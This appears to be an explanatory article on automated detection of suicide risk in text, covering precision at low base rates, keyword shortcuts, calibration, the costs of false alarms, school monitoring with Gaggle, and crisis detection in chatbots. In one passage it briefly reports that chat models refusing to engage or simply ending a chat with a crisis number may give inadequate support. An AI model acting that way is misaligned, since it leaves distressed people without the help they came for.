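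A filter that does very well on a test set can still raise mostly false alarms in use, where few messages are positive. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) presents a filter from the health company Verily that detects several kinds of mental health crisis, including abuse and neglect. On 1,800 test messages, about half of them positive, it made only 16 errors and had a precision of 99.2%. With the same recall (99.0%) and false-positive rate (0.8%), its precision would be about 11% if 1 in 1,000 messages were positive. The test set is too small to show how many false alarms the filter would raise in use, because the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.4% to 1.6%, which would put precision at that prevalence between 6% and 20%.

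A second check can greatly improve precision. If another model examined the 20,880 alerts and kept 95% of the correct ones and only 5% of the false ones, 855 correct alerts and 999 false alarms would remain, a precision of 46%. This assumes that the second model does as well on the first one's mistakes as on other texts, which is unlikely if both rely on the word "suicide".

### Why a threshold can't separate a joke from a disclosure

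A threshold divides texts only by their scores. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.98 to both "Wearing that shirt to the final is social suicide, lol" and "I think about suicide most nights now". It will flag both at any threshold up to 0.98 and neither at a higher one.

This problem is worst with a pure keyword shortcut, because the classifier gives the same high score to every message containing the word and the same low score to every other message. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 positive messages and 10,000 of the negative ones contain "suicide".

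| Threshold | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above both scores | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Between the two scores | 700 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Below both scores | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0 |

To find the other 300 people, the service would have to flag every message. Removing the 10,000 false alarms would also remove the 700 correct alerts.

Real classifiers give a wider range of scores, so changing the threshold has some effect. The invented shortcut classifier from the beginning gave 0.99 to a disclosure with the word, 0.98 to a news report, 0.95 to a denial and 0.12 to a disclosure without the word. A threshold of 0.985 would stop it flagging the news report and the denial, but it would still miss the second disclosure. A threshold low enough to catch that disclosure would flag all four texts. The classifier that used the word only as a cue gave the same texts 0.95,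 0.27, 0.01 and 0.73, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the disclosures from the other two texts.

A developer could also set a lower threshold for texts without the trigger word. This might catch more indirect disclosures, but it would also cause more false alarms among those texts. It would not separate a joke from a disclosure when both contain the word and have the same score, which requires a different model.

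### Calibration and a change of population

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often texts are positive. For example, 80% of the texts it scores at about 0.8 should be positive. Developers check this by grouping texts with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with its share of positive labels.

A classifier that is calibrated on its test set may be badly wrong elsewhere. One reason is a different base rate. If texts within each class stay the same and only the share of positives changes, the correction is

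new odds = old odds × (odds of a positive text in the new data / odds in the old data)

In the invented dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative posts, a post containing "suicide" had odds of 60 to 1 of being positive, or a probability of 98.4%. On a service where 1 in 1,000 messages is positive, the odds fall to 60 to 999, or a probability of 5.7%. A developer who kept a threshold of 0.5 on the original scores would flag messages containing the word, though only about 1 in 18 of them would be disclosures.

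The harmless texts may also differ. In the invented dataset, 1% of negatives contained "suicide". If players on a gaming platform joke about suicide so often that 3% of harmless messages contain the word, the odds are only 20/999 and the probability is 2.0%. Correcting for the base rate alone would give an estimate almost three times the correct value. A threshold can also transfer very badly between datasets. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that, for another kind of detector, a threshold set on one dataset flagged all 120 ordinary conversations from another.

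The usual remedy is to label a sample of messages from the service itself and fit a simple correction to the classifier's logit, such as

new logit = a × z + c

The developer chooses a and c so that the probabilities match the labels. As long as a is positive, the texts stay in the same order, and two texts with the same score before the correction have the same score after it. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still ignore context. For example, if 5% of messages containing "suicide" are disclosures, giving every such message a probability of 0.05 is accurate on average but doesn't help distinguish the disclosures from the other messages.

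### What a false alarm costs

The case for high recall is that a missed person may die, while a false alarm may cause only a moment's annoyance. Some staff also value false alarms. A counsellor at a school in Washington State told reporters that they gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, a copy of an investigation by the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times*. The reviewers of the SafeUT conversations also found signs of real risk in some apparent false alarms.

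The case against over-flagging is that some users will stop disclosing suicidal thoughts if they learn that doing so can bring the police to their home. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people with experience of suicidal crises, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report that many people avoid disclosure because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and that emergency intervention can be particularly dangerous for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence. If users stop disclosing, measured recall could stay at 90% while the service reaches fewer people, because a test set can't include disclosures that nobody wrote.

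Even a correct alert only weakly predicts what someone will do. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. A service that treats every disclosure as an emergency will therefore intervene against the wishes of many people who would have survived anyway.

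A simple calculation shows how the threshold depends on the response. Let F be the harm done by an unnecessary response, and M the harm that the response prevents, on average, when the person really is expressing suicidal thoughts. M is smaller than the harm of a death, because most people at risk don't die and no response always works. For a calibrated probability p, an alert does more good than harm if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which gives

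threshold = F / (F + M)

The table uses invented ratios and applies each response to all 20,880 alerts from the first example. In the last column, one unnecessary response of that kind counts as 1 unit of harm.

| Response | M divided by F | Threshold | Harm prevented minus harm done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 200 | 0.5% | 180,000 − 19,980 = +160,020 |
| Human review | 20 | 4.8% | 18,000 − 19,980 = −1,980 |
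| Emergency call | 1 | 50% | 900 − 19,980 = −19,080 |

The same alerts are easily accurate enough for a banner, slightly too inaccurate for human review and far too inaccurate for an emergency call. People who disagree about over-flagging often disagree about the ratios in the second column. Someone who believes that police visits save many lives and do little damage would choose a much higher ratio for emergency calls, and there is little good evidence on whether that belief is correct.

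Human review takes reviewers' time and intrudes on privacy, because a stranger reads the message. At two minutes each, 20,880 alerts would take 696 hours. With 22 false alarms for every disclosure, reviewers may also develop alarm fatigue and miss disclosures that a low threshold has flagged. A sensible arrangement is to show a banner at a low threshold, send only higher-scoring messages to a reviewer, and consider an emergency call only after a trained person has read the conversation and, if possible, talked to its author.

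A crisis banner can do harm if it replaces the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that ending a chat and displaying a crisis number may not be adequate support. The same objection applies to chat models that refuse to engage.

### Samaritans Radar and Facebook

One of the best-known early systems, Samaritans Radar, searched tweets for certain keywords and phrases, without a trained classifier. The British charity Samaritans launched it in October 2014 as a free Twitter add-on. When Radar found a matching tweet, it emailed any user who had signed up to monitor the account that posted it, with a link to advice on offering support. The charity suspended Radar after nine days and closed it permanently in March 2015.

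The UK's data protection regulator concluded that Samaritans had failed to comply with data protection law in running the Radar app, according to *ICO: Samaritans Radar failed to comply with Data Protection Act* (2015), a post on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs. The recipient of an alert matters as much as its accuracy, because even a correct Radar alert drew another user's attention to a vulnerable person's tweet, and that user might be a friend or somebody who wished them harm.

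Starting in 2017, Facebook used a trained classifier to find posts that suggested suicidal thoughts and passed them to human reviewers, who could contact emergency services.

### Monitoring in schools

Thousands of American schools use monitoring software to look for signs of suicide risk, bullying and violence. *Newsday*, which carried the 2025 investigation by the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times*, describes the technology as machine learning.

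Companies seldom publish how often their alerts are wrong, so the Associated Press used a public records request to obtain data from Lawrence, Kansas, where the product Gaggle had raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Fortune (2025) reports that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

These figures cover every kind of alert, including suspected nudity in a photography class, so they don't give the precision of suicide detection. They may also reflect human review. According to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says trained staff check flagged material for false positives before reporting it to schools, although a lawsuit alleges that outside contractors do this work. If staff did check the Lawrence alerts, the share of false alarms was presumably higher before that review.

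A word list, a topic classifier or a transformer could flag an essay about *Romeo and Juliet*, so the homework alerts are not evidence of a keyword shortcut. The figures also do not measure recall, because nobody counted the distressed pupils the software missed.

A low error rate per text can still affect many students. If software wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts and a student writes 100 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, assuming the errors are independent. Value the Markets reports that in the district around Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the total, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year. At one arts school the share was about one in four. Some of those alerts were surely justified, so these shares are not error rates.

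In Polk County, Florida, Gaggle flagged some 500 students over four years, and at least 72 children were arrested or hospitalized against their will, according to Futurism. It is unknown how many of the 72 were in danger. Newsday reports that the investigation's journalists accidentally received almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which had no password protection, so anyone with the link could read them. A false alarm can therefore expose a student's private writing even if the school takes no further action.

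The Knight Institute, which has brought a lawsuit over school surveillance, says monitoring has revealed private details about students' sexuality. It notes that journalism students in Lawrence persuaded their school to exempt their files from the monitoring software Gaggle, arguing that it would discourage critical reporting. According to the Associated Press, no independent research has confirmed the industry's claim that such tools have saved thousands of lives.

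### Detecting suicide risk in conversations with chatbots

The trained classifier behind Anthropic's helpline banner uses a deliberately broad label that covers the writer's own suicidal ideation, people asking how to help someone else, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. A banner on a message from a worried friend is therefore correct, though it would be a false positive under the definition used for most classifiers here. The broad label suits a response that burdens the user little, but it would be a poor basis for calling an ambulance.

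Anthropic has published percentages for Claude's replies but not for the classifier. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk. That figure doesn't measure how often the banner appears unnecessarily or fails to appear when needed. In an independent test, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm.

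OpenAI also uses trained classifiers. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company admitted that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting thresholds. It also said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Saltz and Leibowicz, who compared six companies' public policies in early 2026, knew of none that passed such cases to the police or connected users directly with human support.

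OpenAI has since added a response that is stronger than a banner but weaker than an emergency call. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate someone they trust. If an automated system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send a short notice. The notice says that self-harm came up but includes no part of the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice may not always reflect what the user is going through. Unlike Samaritans Radar, the feature lets the monitored person choose the recipient in advance.

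*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that record signs of risk for ChatGPT to use in later conversations. In OpenAI's internal tests on long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. OpenAI does not report a false-alarm rate for these notes, and an unjustified note could affect more than one conversation.

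OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and the same share of them would be about 1.35 million people a week. That is too many conversations for any company's trained staff to read carefully, which is one reason most users see only an automatic response.

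*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) contains unusually detailed error data from real use. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Ash uses a classifier tuned for high recall, then a language model that checks the classifier's alerts to improve precision. If the language model confirms an alert, Ash shows a banner, but the conversation can continue normally, for instance when someone mentions a past attempt and is not currently at risk.

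The researchers had a separate language model search 20,000 real conversations for suicide or self-injury risk. It marked 800, of which Ash's classifier had flagged 456. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and found real risk in 80. The chatbot itself, which serves as a second safeguard, had provided crisis resources in 77 of these known misses. The other three concerned self-injury without suicidal intent.

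Even if all 456 flagged conversations involved real risk, the classifier's recall among the marked conversations was no higher than 85% (456/536). The paper reports an overall failure rate of 0.38% (3 of 800), but the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800 conversations. Excluding those raises the rate to at least 0.56%. Stamatis and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound because nobody read the conversations the language model had not marked. They did not measure false positives.

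Other evidence on chatbots is mixed. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes an evaluation in *Nature Medicine* which found that OpenAI's health tool triggered crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans. *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reported progress, while *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported that chatbots recognise distress well but often fail to refer users to help. A service should therefore test the response separately from the detector.

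Some companies now sell or release more specialised detectors. Sword Health says general safety classifiers treat all mentions of self-harm alike, and that its own MindGuard models raise far fewer false alarms at high recall. It reports an AUC of up to 0.982, which is good, but AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a buyer still needs to know the false-positive rate at the threshold the service will use.

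### Monitoring after release

Most services review only the alerts, so they can measure precision but not how many disclosures the classifier missed. Reading a random sample of unflagged messages doesn't solve this, because disclosures are too rare. In the first example, only 100 of the 979,120 unflagged messages are disclosures, so a sample of 3,000 will probably contain none. When a random sample of n messages contains no disclosures, the upper 95% confidence limit for their rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 messages this is 0.1%, so the classifier could still have missed about 979 disclosures.

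An audit is more efficient if it also includes messages that are more likely to be disclosures, such as those just below the threshold and those that a second model flags. If the second model flags 2,000 of the unflagged messages, and two people read a random 500 of those and find 10 disclosures, the estimate for the group is 2,000 × 10/500, or 40 missed disclosures. The service should still read a random sample of all unflagged messages, because both models may miss the same kind of message.

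The service should measure error rates on the same slices as before release, and reviewers again need to read cleared texts as well as flagged ones. The service should also track the share of messages flagged each day, which requires no labels. If that share doubles after a celebrity's suicide, staff should read a sample of the new alerts before anyone raises the threshold, because both news comments and real disclosures may have increased.

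Developers need people who know how users write, such as moderators, counsellors and young people, to keep up with new slang. One of Ash's users made up a private code of symbols and colours for self-harm and degrees of risk. Ash's classifier missed later messages written only in this code, while the chatbot interpreted them correctly using the earlier conversation. When a new expression becomes common, the developer should add minimal pairs containing it to the test suite and collect both disclosures and harmless uses for training, so that the expression doesn't become another trigger word.

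The service should also decide before release what would make it withdraw the model and who has the authority to do so. The limits below are suggestions.

| Check | How often | When to withdraw the model or response |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal-pair suite, including new pairs | Monthly and after every change | Fewer than 80 of 100 pairs correct in any category |
| False-positive rate for texts with a trigger word | Weekly | The whole 95% interval lies above the agreed limit |
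| Disclosures found among unflagged texts | Weekly | The estimated number missed exceeds the agreed limit two weeks in a row |
| Time from alert to human review | Daily | Urgent alerts wait longer than the service has promised on three days in a week |
| Harm caused by a response | Every case | An alert leads to an unjustified police visit or exposes private information |

In the last case, the service can suspend the harmful response and leave the banner running. If it has to withdraw the classifier itself, it can return to an earlier version that still passes the tests, or keep a helpline link visible to every user until a replacement is ready.
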